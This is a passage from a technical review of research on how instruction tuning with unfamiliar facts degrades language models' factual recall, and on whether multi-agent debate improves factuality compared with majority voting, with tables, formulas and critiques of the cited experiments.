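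The formula correctly predicts the order of the four rows but poorly predicts the size of the effects. Under the fuller theory, interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. If the similarities in the table are the relevant overlaps, a million identifiers should produce at least 20 times as much interference as 10,000 name-like places, but they did less than half as much damage. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and it is best treated as a description of how the interference arises.

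A weaker form of the behavioural account is also still possible. The experiment is evidence against a guessing habit that spreads evenly to every question, but a model could learn to guess about things that look like ordinary places and not about strings of random characters. The damage that Gekhman and colleagues found across different kinds of question also remains unexplained, unless the names in those questions happened to resemble one another. Interference is the better explanation of why a tuned model loses facts it had, but the experiment didn't test whether tuning also makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could never answer.

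In 2024, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues had already noticed similar mix-ups in ordinary instruction tuning in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They had experts mark false or unhelpful phrases in the responses of tuned Llama 2 models and look for their origins. The experts traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to training examples about related concepts. For instance, the response to a question about the largest and shortest words in English used material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The figure was only 13.9% for models tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. But tracing a phrase by reading is weaker evidence than removing the training example and seeing whether the error disappears.

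### Tuning without the losses

If new facts cause the damage, a developer can try to stop the model from learning them. Language models have attention layers and feed-forward layers, and researchers associate stored facts more closely with the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers and froze the rest. The model still learned to answer in the required form and kept nearly all its old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to teach only a format.

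The paper is inconsistent about how far this works. In its results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training all the attention layers is enough to prevent the losses. But according to an appendix on larger models, that isn't enough, and training must be limited to a single component of attention.

Self-distillation is meant for developers who do want the model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then continued training on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

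$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the example answers. The second grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets how much weight this term gets. The model can therefore learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the second term penalizes every other change in its predictions.

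| Training on known and unknown facts | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, the model lost only about two points on old facts and still learned nearly all the new ones. LoRA helped much less than Ghosh and colleagues' results might suggest, probably because here the model trained until it had learned the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights directly didn't work well either. Under self-distillation, the model's internal representations of the held-out places drifted about half as far as under standard tuning, and about as far as when the new places had random identifiers. This fits the interference account but doesn't prove it, because self-distillation penalises changed predictions,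 which would presumably also hold back a new habit of guessing.

Kaplan and colleagues then tried both methods on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which are much closer to ordinary instruction data. They tested recall with 229 questions that the base model could reliably answer. For 200 instructions, they had another model compare the responses with reference answers.

| Tuning on Alpaca | Recall after three passes | Recall after five passes | Responses preferred (after four passes) |
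|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 39% |
| Standard | 86.9% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 84.7% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 85.2% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The paper emphasises that standard tuning lost 7.4 points from its peak, but at that peak, after three passes, the model scored almost five points above the base model and higher than either alternative. By the fifth pass it scored 2.6 points below the base model. That is a difference of six questions, too few to show that standard tuning left the model worse than it started. Self-distillation finished 13 questions ahead of standard tuning, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it helps when training runs long.

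Other methods, such as FLAME, restrict the training data to facts the model already knows. Self-distillation avoids this filtering, since it used the raw Alpaca examples.

### Which new facts do the most harm

How unknown facts are distributed in the training set may matter more than their overall share. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained a small Qwen model on the biographies of 2,000 of them. They used facts about half of those people as the known facts for tuning and wrote the test questions about the other half. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

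When all the birth years in the tuning data belonged to new people, the model's accuracy on birth years it had already learned fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by about three points at most, since the tuning data for those still used facts the model had learned. The same pattern held for each attribute in turn. On a set of real questions based on Wikipedia data, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

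Accuracy held up much better when training mixed known and unknown facts about the same attribute. When Dang and colleagues kept the known birth years and swapped in a small share of unknown ones, accuracy fell only gradually. When they removed the known birth years, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. Some of that drop may reflect lost practice, because the model then saw far fewer birth-year questions overall. But accuracy on the Wikipedia questions also fell more steeply, and lack of practice with birth years is a less natural explanation for that.

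A dataset with few unknown facts overall could still do harm if those facts cluster in one kind of question, such as the dosages of new drugs. Dang and colleagues repeated the main experiment with real facts and found a similar pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the affected kind of question and 7% on the broader Wikipedia set.

They also looked at attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each part of the question. The more unknown facts the model trained on, the less it attended to the person's name when it produced the answer. It then had to rely more on the rest of the question, and "When was … born?" gives no indication of the year. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier state reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift in attention causes some of them.

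The harm spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. After unknown facts had damaged performance on one reasoning task, Dang and colleagues tested variants of it. Performance fell by an average of 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. This is compatible with interference, but also with a habit triggered by a question's phrasing.

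Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, while training on the same examples in shuffled order gave worse results. Accuracy recovered even for attributes that the known facts didn't cover. Learning where other people went to university can't teach a model when someone was born, so the birth years it had failed to give must still have been in the weights.

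"Forgetting" is therefore a misleading word for much of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues also allow for this, suggesting that interference may disrupt access to a fact without erasing it. Although the user gets a wrong answer either way, the difference matters to developers because a fact that is hard to reach is much easier to recover than one that is gone.

### From small experiments to commercial training runs

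None of these experiments varied the share of unknown facts in the full training run of a large commercial assistant. Kaplan and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the larger ones, accuracy on highly known facts was 11–12 points lower after standard tuning than after training on known facts alone, a smaller loss than in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their theory also predicts less interference when a model has longer internal vectors and has learned a fact more firmly, both of which are usually true of larger models. Dang and colleagues report that their key findings held in models of up to 32 billion parameters. So the problem persists in mid-sized models, but it would be a mistake to apply the 15-point figure to a frontier system.

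The controlled experiments also relied more heavily than usual on unfamiliar facts. Half the examples were isolated facts that the model didn't know, and Kaplan and colleagues kept training until it had memorised them, with 50 passes through the data for self-distillation. By contrast, knowledge recall made up only about 11% of the Tülu 3 prompts, and the model presumably knew some of those facts already. On Alpaca, the closest thing to normal practice in these studies, recall improved for three passes before it declined.

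But short training isn't a complete protection. Dang and colleagues' model lost half its accuracy on an attribute after three passes, when every example of that attribute was new. The damage seems to depend on how many times training updates the weights on unfamiliar material. In a related test, they trained a model further on invented questions. Accuracy on birth years fell by 9.5 points when each update used 16 examples, and by 40 points when each used one, which meant many more updates on the same data. Commercial runs use far more data than any of these experiments, so even a modest share of unfamiliar facts could lead to many updates.

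Who writes the responses also matters. Schulman's argument is most worrying when a small model learns from a much larger one, or from experts with a search engine. If a company's own model writes the responses, they will mostly contain things that model or a closely related one already knows. Large models should also know more facts to begin with, but they still recall many unreliably, as Calderon and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models lost more accuracy on facts they recalled unreliably than on the ones they knew best.

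Comparisons of released models can't establish whether instruction tuning teaches models to guess. An early example is *Med-HALT*, a 2023 test of medical hallucinations by Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu. Its results seemed to show severe harm. The largest Llama 2 base model averaged 72% on the reasoning tests, and the chat version averaged 11%. On a test of whether models could spot nonsensical medical questions, they scored 97% and 5%. But that test contained only nonsensical questions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On two of the other tests, the chat model's output was unreadable in 41% and 25% of cases, and Pal and colleagues counted those as failures. All three Llama 2 chat models did better on average than their base versions at recalling the titles and links of medical papers. The chat models had also gone through preference training, so the differences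 can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

Developers may also have acted on the warning already. Gekhman and colleagues say that Meta's Llama 3 team drew on their findings when tuning the model. A company that keeps unfamiliar facts out of its tuning examples would see little of this harm, so its released models couldn't be used to measure how much damage those facts could have done.

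## The case that agents checking one another make answers more factual

If tuning leaves a model prone to guessing, multi-agent checking may still catch some of its errors before they reach the user.

### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. It works with any model that accepts and returns text:

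1. Several agents, normally copies of one model, answer the question without seeing one another's answers.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, with a request to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds, reading the latest answers each time.
4. If the final answers to a short question still differ, the majority answer wins.

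From the second round on, agent *i* samples its answer to question *x* like this:

$$y_i^{(r)} \sim P_\theta\bigl(\,\cdot \mid x,\; y_i^{(r-1)},\; \{y_j^{(r-1)}\}_{j \neq i}\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the round and *y* is an answer. Only the text after the bar changes between rounds, so debate can help only if reading the other answers makes a true statement more likely.

Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. Each agent answered independently in the first round and revised its answer in the second, so the group wrote six answers in total. Prompts that encouraged agents to hold on to their own answers slowed agreement but led to better final answers.

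### Why comparison can expose an invention

*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) puts the premise plainly: several responses from one model tend to contain different invented details, while the details they share are likely to be true. A little probability shows when this holds. Suppose an agent gives the true value of some detail with probability *p* and each false value *k* with probability *q*<sub>k</sub>. If two agents answer independently and agree, the chance that they are right is:

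$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + \sum_k q_k^2}$$

Agreement between two agents is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the model's errors are spread across many different wrong answers. Suppose a model names the right university 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among twelve wrong ones. When two agents using this model agree, they are right 84% of the time. If the model instead names the same wrong university whenever it errs, they are right only 31% of the time when they agree, even though the model is just as accurate.

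The following illustration uses an invented computer scientist and three invented drafts of her biography. It shows what a successful exchange might do.

| Detail | Truth | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Databases | Databases | Databases | Databases | Databases |
| Doctorate | Edinburgh | Edinburgh | Edinburgh | Manchester | Edinburgh |
| Major award | None | Turing Award | Knuth Prize | Not mentioned | Dropped |
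| Employer | Bell Labs | IBM | IBM | IBM | IBM |
| Textbook | Wrote one | Not mentioned | Wrote one | Not mentioned | Dropped |

Six of the twelve claims in the drafts are true, compared with two of the three in the final version. The exchange corrects the one doctorate that differed from the others and removes both awards. But the error about IBM remains because the agents share it, and the final version leaves out a true statement about the textbook because only one agent mentioned it.

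Du and colleagues' own example had a more mixed result. Two agents wrote about the computer scientist David S. Johnson. One credited him with the 2013 Turing Award, which he never won, and the other mentioned the Knuth Prize, which he did win. In the next round, the first agent added the Knuth Prize but kept the Turing Award.

In another example, one agent gave Spain as the birthplace of the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez and the other gave Cuba. Both then settled on Cuba, which was right, whereas a vote would have been tied. Du and colleagues suggest why such an exchange might reach the right answer. When they asked agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in everything. But an agent's answer was easy to change when the model was uncertain of a fact, and hard to change when many copies of the model had given the same answer. If the model is more certain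 of true facts than of invented ones, this difference gives the true ones extra weight. In the Lozano-Pérez example, both agents also claimed to have done "further research", although neither could look anything up, so a confidently worded final answer is not evidence that an agent checked it.

### What the original experiments found

The original factual tests used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. For the paper's published 2024 version, Du and colleagues also ran the MMLU multiple-choice exam on GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 chat model. In the table, "self-review" means that one agent checked its own answer. The vote used six independent answers to match the number written in a debate.

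| Test and model | One answer | Self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Valid chess moves, GPT-3.5 | 29.3% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 45.2% |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 47.7% |

The first version of the paper compared debate with voting on arithmetic, school mathematics and chess strategy, but not on the factual tasks. The stated reason was that individual responses were "not easily comparable", which seems weak for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The published version adds voting results for MMLU and the factual chess task, so only the biographies lack that comparison.

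The MMLU gains are modest evidence on their own. The GPT-3.5 test had 100 questions, so debate beat a single answer by about seven questions and the vote by about four. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appeared in three models.

A much larger study, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), also found that debate improved on a single answer. It ran three agents for three rounds with 23 open models. Debate raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 76.5% on MMLU and from 72.6% to 78.3% on a common-sense test, although voting did at least as well at the same budget. Some of the gain may have come from fewer answers being in an unusable format. One small Llama model scored 17% on MMLU when working alone, worse than guessing, and 49% after debate.

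The biography result is harder to interpret because of how Du and colleagues scored it. They collected facts from Wikipedia about 524 computer scientists and asked ChatGPT whether each fact was consistent with the generated biography. They ignored the facts on which it answered "uncertain", so the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{facts judged consistent}}{\text{facts judged consistent} + \text{facts judged inconsistent}}$$

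Unlike FActScore, this score starts from the reference facts, so an invented prize doesn't lower the score unless it conflicts with one of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their first version. They later checked 100 of ChatGPT's judgements by hand and agreed with 93, so the grader was fairly reliable at judging biographies against the reference facts. The increase from 66.0% to 73.8% is therefore good evidence that the biographies agreed better with those facts, but it can't show that they contained fewer inventions. The test is still in use, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to biographies by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

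Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task with 40 computer scientists and checked the claims in the biographies themselves. Among claims that the reference articles could confirm or contradict, the supported share was 54.6% for one agent and 55.6% after debate. It rose for 13 of the 23 models and fell for 10. This makes the biography gain look much less dependable than the gain on multiple-choice questions, though it doesn't prove that the original gain with ChatGPT was an artefact, because most of the models were small. The check also leaves out claims that the articles don't cover, which probably include many invented claims.

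### When every agent starts out wrong

Du and colleagues report many cases in which all the agents started with wrong answers but reached the right one. They asked three agents for the value of 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. The agents answered 236, −214 and 210, and in the next round all three gave the correct answer, 160. In a word problem about a download that has to restart, ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After receiving Bard's worked solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160 minutes.

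A vote on the first answers couldn't have produced either result, so debate can do more than pick an answer that one agent already has. Arithmetic suits debate well because every step can be recomputed from the question, and a wrong answer may contain useful work. In the first example, the wrong answer of 210 is the value of 14 × 15, a correct intermediate step.

Agents can't check a person's birthplace by recomputing it. If the model stores the fact but fails to recall it, another agent's draft might help it do so, much as a change of wording did with the invented capitals. This is plausible, but the examples in the body of the paper where agents recover from errors involve calculation, not recall.

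They also lack a control in which agents try again without reading one another's answers. A single agent got 67% of the arithmetic problems right, so a second try alone would often succeed. Questions that three agents all got wrong are presumably harder than average, but agents would still correct some of their answers by chance.

Two further tests come closer to isolating the effect of the exchange between agents. Du and colleagues had several agents review their own answers and then vote, which scored 65.0% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for debate. When agents debated but saw only each other's final answers, not the reasoning, they scored 63.0%, about the same as a single agent. With only 100 questions, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that seeing other agents' reasoning matters more than knowing that they disagree.

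Ferreira and colleagues counted how often discussion overturned a wrong majority, which is a more common situation than everyone being wrong. Groups of identical models overturned 42.9% of their wrong first-round majorities, and teams of different models overturned 63.7%. This is evidence that discussion can correct errors a vote would keep, but it has to be weighed against the right majorities that discussion overturns, which those percentages leave out.

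### Cross-examination

Debate compares several answers to one question. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) instead had one agent question another about a single claim, on the theory that a false claim will conflict with something else the questioned agent says.

An agent called the examiner reads a claim and writes questions about it, which a second agent, the examinee, answers. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before it judges the claim correct or incorrect. One model can play both roles. In one example, a model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

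Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with asking the model whether it was sure. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, asking caught 20% of GPT-3's false claims, one cross-examination caught 65%, and a vote over three cross-examinations caught 72%. With each method, slightly more than 80% of the rejected claims were false.

GPT-3 answered about 74% of these questions correctly. If a system withheld every claim that a single examination rejected, the share of errors among its remaining answers would fall from about 26% to 11%, and it would lose about 5% of its correct answers. That would be a large improvement for many users, but it comes entirely from better abstention, because cross-examination only accepts or rejects claims and doesn't correct false ones.

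The method works poorly when a model's false answers are consistent with one another. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions incorrectly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube, so they did not contradict each other.

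### Panels, layers and judges

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies found in searches up to July 2025 and counted 151 distinct designs. Most stay close to the original design. In 72%, every agent can read every other agent's messages, in 86% the agents pass on their messages unedited, and 82% include debates among copies of one model. Only 6% let agents retrieve outside information. The review concludes that researchers adopted this pattern by convention and seldom compared it with the alternatives.

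In 39% of designs, a designated agent acts as judge and makes the final decision. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) describes an early example by Liang and colleagues, in which agents argue "tit for tat" before a judge decides. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a single agent stops producing new ideas once it is confident of an answer. The self-review results on MMLU are consistent with this, since GPT-3.5 did worse after checking its own work. But adding opponents and a judge does not always improve accuracy. When Du and colleagues ran Liang's design on MMLU, it scored 46.0%, well below the score for a single answer.

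Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, describe two other common arrangements. In a panel, three agents with different medical specialties answer separately, and a moderator writes the final answer, keeping only conclusions that at least two of them support. In a layered design, three agents propose answers, three more read all the proposals and answer again, and a final agent combines the results. The panel's rule removes claims that only one specialist made, whether invented or true. The layered design gives later agents more freedom to rewrite, so they could keep true observations that the panel would drop, or add new errors.

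Specialised roles can also divide up the reading. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that a single agent often settled on the main clause of a text and missed an exception, while agents with different roles were more likely to notice it. This is a gain in faithfulness to a supplied text, and roles are less obviously useful when agents answer from memory. Telling agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised Du and colleagues' MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, but in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, much stranger personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 78.3% to 73.9%.

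Other designs grade an answer instead of improving it. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), a "clerk" agent splits a long answer into atomic claims, a "jury" looks up and debates each one, and a judge combines the verdicts into a score.

Debate also has an older meaning, as a way to help a weaker judge choose between answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a proposal in which two agents argue before a human. In a later version, two debaters read a text that the judge can't see, and they may show the judge only quotations that a tool has matched against it. Researchers measure success by how often the judge chooses correctly. A debater may have to defend a false answer, whereas agents in Du and colleagues' procedure revise their own answers and have no side to defend. The two kinds of debate need separate evidence, because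 an argument can help a judge who lacks the text without giving anything new to agents that already share the same knowledge.

### Why an exchange might beat a vote on long answers

Two agents can easily give the same birth year, but they will almost never write the same biography. A vote therefore can't pick the most common biography, which is why Du and colleagues left that entry in their table blank. An agent that reads three drafts can compare them detail by detail and write a coherent new version. This is the best reason to expect an exchange between agents to do something a vote can't.

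Voting can, however, be applied to the parts of an answer. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) splits several long answers into sentences, groups those that make similar points and merges the consistent ones into a final answer. The agents never read one another's work. In Ferreira and colleagues' biography test, pooling nine independent drafts also scored higher than a debate, although part of that lead came from the way pooling affects the score.

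Counting claims still treats silence as a lack of support, a weakness that an exchange between agents could avoid. In the illustration above, only one agent mentioned the textbook, so a count would discard it even if the other two would have recognised the title. An agent that reads another's draft might confirm a fact it stores but would never have volunteered. The effect on factuality depends on whether agents recognise true details more reliably than they accept plausible inventions. Du and colleagues' biography scores can't settle that, because they miss most inventions.

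## The case that the gain comes from voting and extra computation

Much of the evidence for debate comes from comparisons with a single answer. The extra attempts and the final vote could account for debate's gain in these comparisons even if the agents never read one another's answers.

### Five agents on seven tests

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting in groups of five copies of a small model. For voting, they scored the majority vote on the copies' first answers. In the debates, the copies also gave first answers, but then debated for two, three or five rounds before voting, so debate always used more computation.

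The seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and picking the reply that people preferred. The table shows four of them, with two rounds of debate.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B: one answer | Debate | Vote | Llama 3.1 8B: one answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
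| School mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Average of all seven | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

Voting had the highest average for both models. For Qwen, though, voting's three-point lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic. On the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

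The medical test is the closest of the seven to a test of factual knowledge, and neither debate nor voting clearly won on it. Debate beat voting by three questions out of 272 with Qwen and lost by nine with Llama. Longer debates made no difference to Qwen's medical score, but Llama's fell to 74.6% after five rounds, about the same as its score with a single answer. With three copies of GPT-4, voting led by a point on arithmetic, and debate led by less than a point on common-sense questions.

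Choi and colleagues also found why earlier work may have favoured debate. When they used Du and colleagues' original method to extract the final answers to school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The old method missed many correct answers, but apparently fewer after a debate.

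### What five votes can do

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five agents independently picks the right one with probability *p*. The majority is right when at least three agents are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. With *p* = 0.4, the total is 0.317. Voting therefore makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favours, whether that answer is true or false. On a test with equal numbers of questions at *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, a single answer and the vote are both right half the time.

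A vote, like agreement between two agents, is more reliable when a model's errors vary. Choi and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct vote approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

Arithmetic errors tend to scatter over many wrong answers, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways. That may be why voting raised Qwen's arithmetic score by almost 18 points and its medical score by less than one. A common misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, so extra votes only make that answer win more reliably. Most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled also recurred.

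### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why the exchange added so little. In their model, an agent keeps a positive tally for each possible answer. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then uses them to draw an answer. Averaged over these draws, the probability of each answer is its tally divided by *A*, the sum of all the tallies. The probability of the right answer, *p*, is the agent's belief in that answer.

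In each round, the agent reads *n* answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's tally each time that answer appears. If *c* of the answers are right, its new belief in the right answer is:

$$p' = \frac{Ap + c}{A + n}$$

Now assume that the agents it reads have an average belief in the right answer equal to its own:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j = p$$

The expected number of right answers is then *np*, which gives:

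$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition in every round, because they start with the same tallies and make the same additions to them.

An agent with a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If it reads five answers from agents with the same belief, three are right on average, which leaves its belief at 9/15, or 0.6. In any one debate, its belief can rise to 0.73 if all five answers are right or fall to 0.40 if none are, but these changes cancel out on average.

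The final vote can even become slightly less accurate, because agents that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after one round. If the starting tallies are 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the agents much easier to sway, the vote's accuracy after one round drops to 64.6%.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That assumption may fail in a real debate. If a sound calculation persuades more agents than a faulty one, belief in the right answer will tend to rise. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from debate, but it shows that a benefit requires right answers to have more influence than wrong ones.

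Choi and colleagues show that even when the agents hold different beliefs, the group's combined belief stays the same on average if all the agents read one another's answers and their tallies have the same total. A weak agent should improve by reading stronger agents' answers, but the stronger agents also read the weak one's, which offsets the gain.

Real agents only partly fit this account. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. Qwen's average stayed at about 80% on the medical test, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The figures appear to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic they start at 54.0%, although single agents got 81.4% right, so the first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy a lot. The 512-token limit on responses may explain some of that drop, because it could have cut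 off agents that wrote more after reading the others' responses.

The 23-model study by Ferreira and colleagues departs from the theory in the other direction. Their agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so right answers had more influence. But an exchange can help individual agents and still not beat a vote, because a vote on independent answers also overrules many individual errors.

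### What counts as an equal budget

Several experiments from 2026 compare debate with methods that cost roughly as much. They measure cost differently, because agents in a debate have to read as well as write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers use as many tokens as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, if each agent reads the others' latest answers:

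$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

Here *r* is the response's share of the tokens in one independent attempt (prompt plus response). If the prompt and response are equally long, three agents that answer once and revise twice use as many tokens as 15 independent attempts, although they write only nine responses.

Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods nine answers each, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten agents either debate or revise their own answers alone, with a vote at the end in both cases. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave every agent the same limited window for reading and writing, so each answer an agent read left it less room to reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment included an estimate of how accurate voting would be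 if it used as many tokens in total as the debate.

| Study | Knowledge test | Debate | No exchange | Mathematics test | Debate | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | MMLU | 76.5% | 76.8% | School mathematics | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna (Qwen) | MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 47.9% | 50.6% | School mathematics | 88.8% | 89.7% |
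| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | MMLU-Pro | 56.7% | 58.1% | – | – | – |

The figures from Nguyen and colleagues are averages over five models, using the group size that worked best for debate. MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Hard are harder variants of the MMLU exam, and GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school math problems with larger ones.

Debate isn't clearly ahead on either kind of test in the table, and some of the differences are too small to mean much. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the 95% interval for debate runs from 6.5 points behind voting to 3.5 points ahead, so debate could still have a small advantage. In the same experiment, a layered design whose agents rewrote earlier proposals was 7.2 points behind voting, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

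The largest gap in the table, six points on MMLU-Hard, comes from 100 questions that Bertalanič and Fortuna ran three times. Their two other models also did worse with debate on this test, but only by about three points each. Their most dramatic result is on GSM-Hard, where Ministral scored 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after revising alone. This result deserves little weight because agents had only 350 tokens for each response. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers after debate were invalid. They raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard.

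Nguyen and colleagues report that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The share was 96% for MMLU-Pro and common-sense questions and 91% for mathematics. However, the 93% figure includes settings with very small context windows. With 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, partly because some debating agents had almost no room left to reason. For Qwen on school mathematics, the lead was below one point at 6,000 tokens, and the two methods remained about equal up to 32,000. An assistant with a large window would avoid this penalty, but it would still need computation for the extra reading.

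In a smaller test, Nguyen and colleagues held constant how much each agent could reason and had each one read one other answer. The effect on MMLU-Pro depended on the model, with Qwen's individual accuracy falling by 3.8 points and Falcon's rising by 4.1.

Adding rounds after the first exchange rarely improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams that each combined different models. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% with further rounds.

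Ferreira and colleagues also show that a technical limit can easily decide the comparison. Some debate transcripts exceeded the token window, and the agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. After the window was enlarged, debate's average deficit against voting shrank from 1.8 points to less than 0.1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate led voting by 3.2 points until they noticed that some models had too small a reasoning limit, which mainly hurt the independent answers. With the limit corrected, debate was 0.6 points behind.

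### How far the evidence covers facts

None of these knowledge tests measures plain recall. MMLU and its variants are multiple-choice tests that mix facts with reasoning, and MMLU-Hard consists of physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Recalling a person's birthplace without options to choose from is a different problem. The results on mathematics are even weaker evidence about recall.

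The evidence on long answers is even weaker. In Ferreira and colleagues' biography test, independent drafts scored nine points higher than debate, but the score for independent drafts used claims pooled from nine drafts, while the score for debate used claims pooled from three. The pooling also discards no claims, so it is not a vote on individual claims and does not produce one finished biography.

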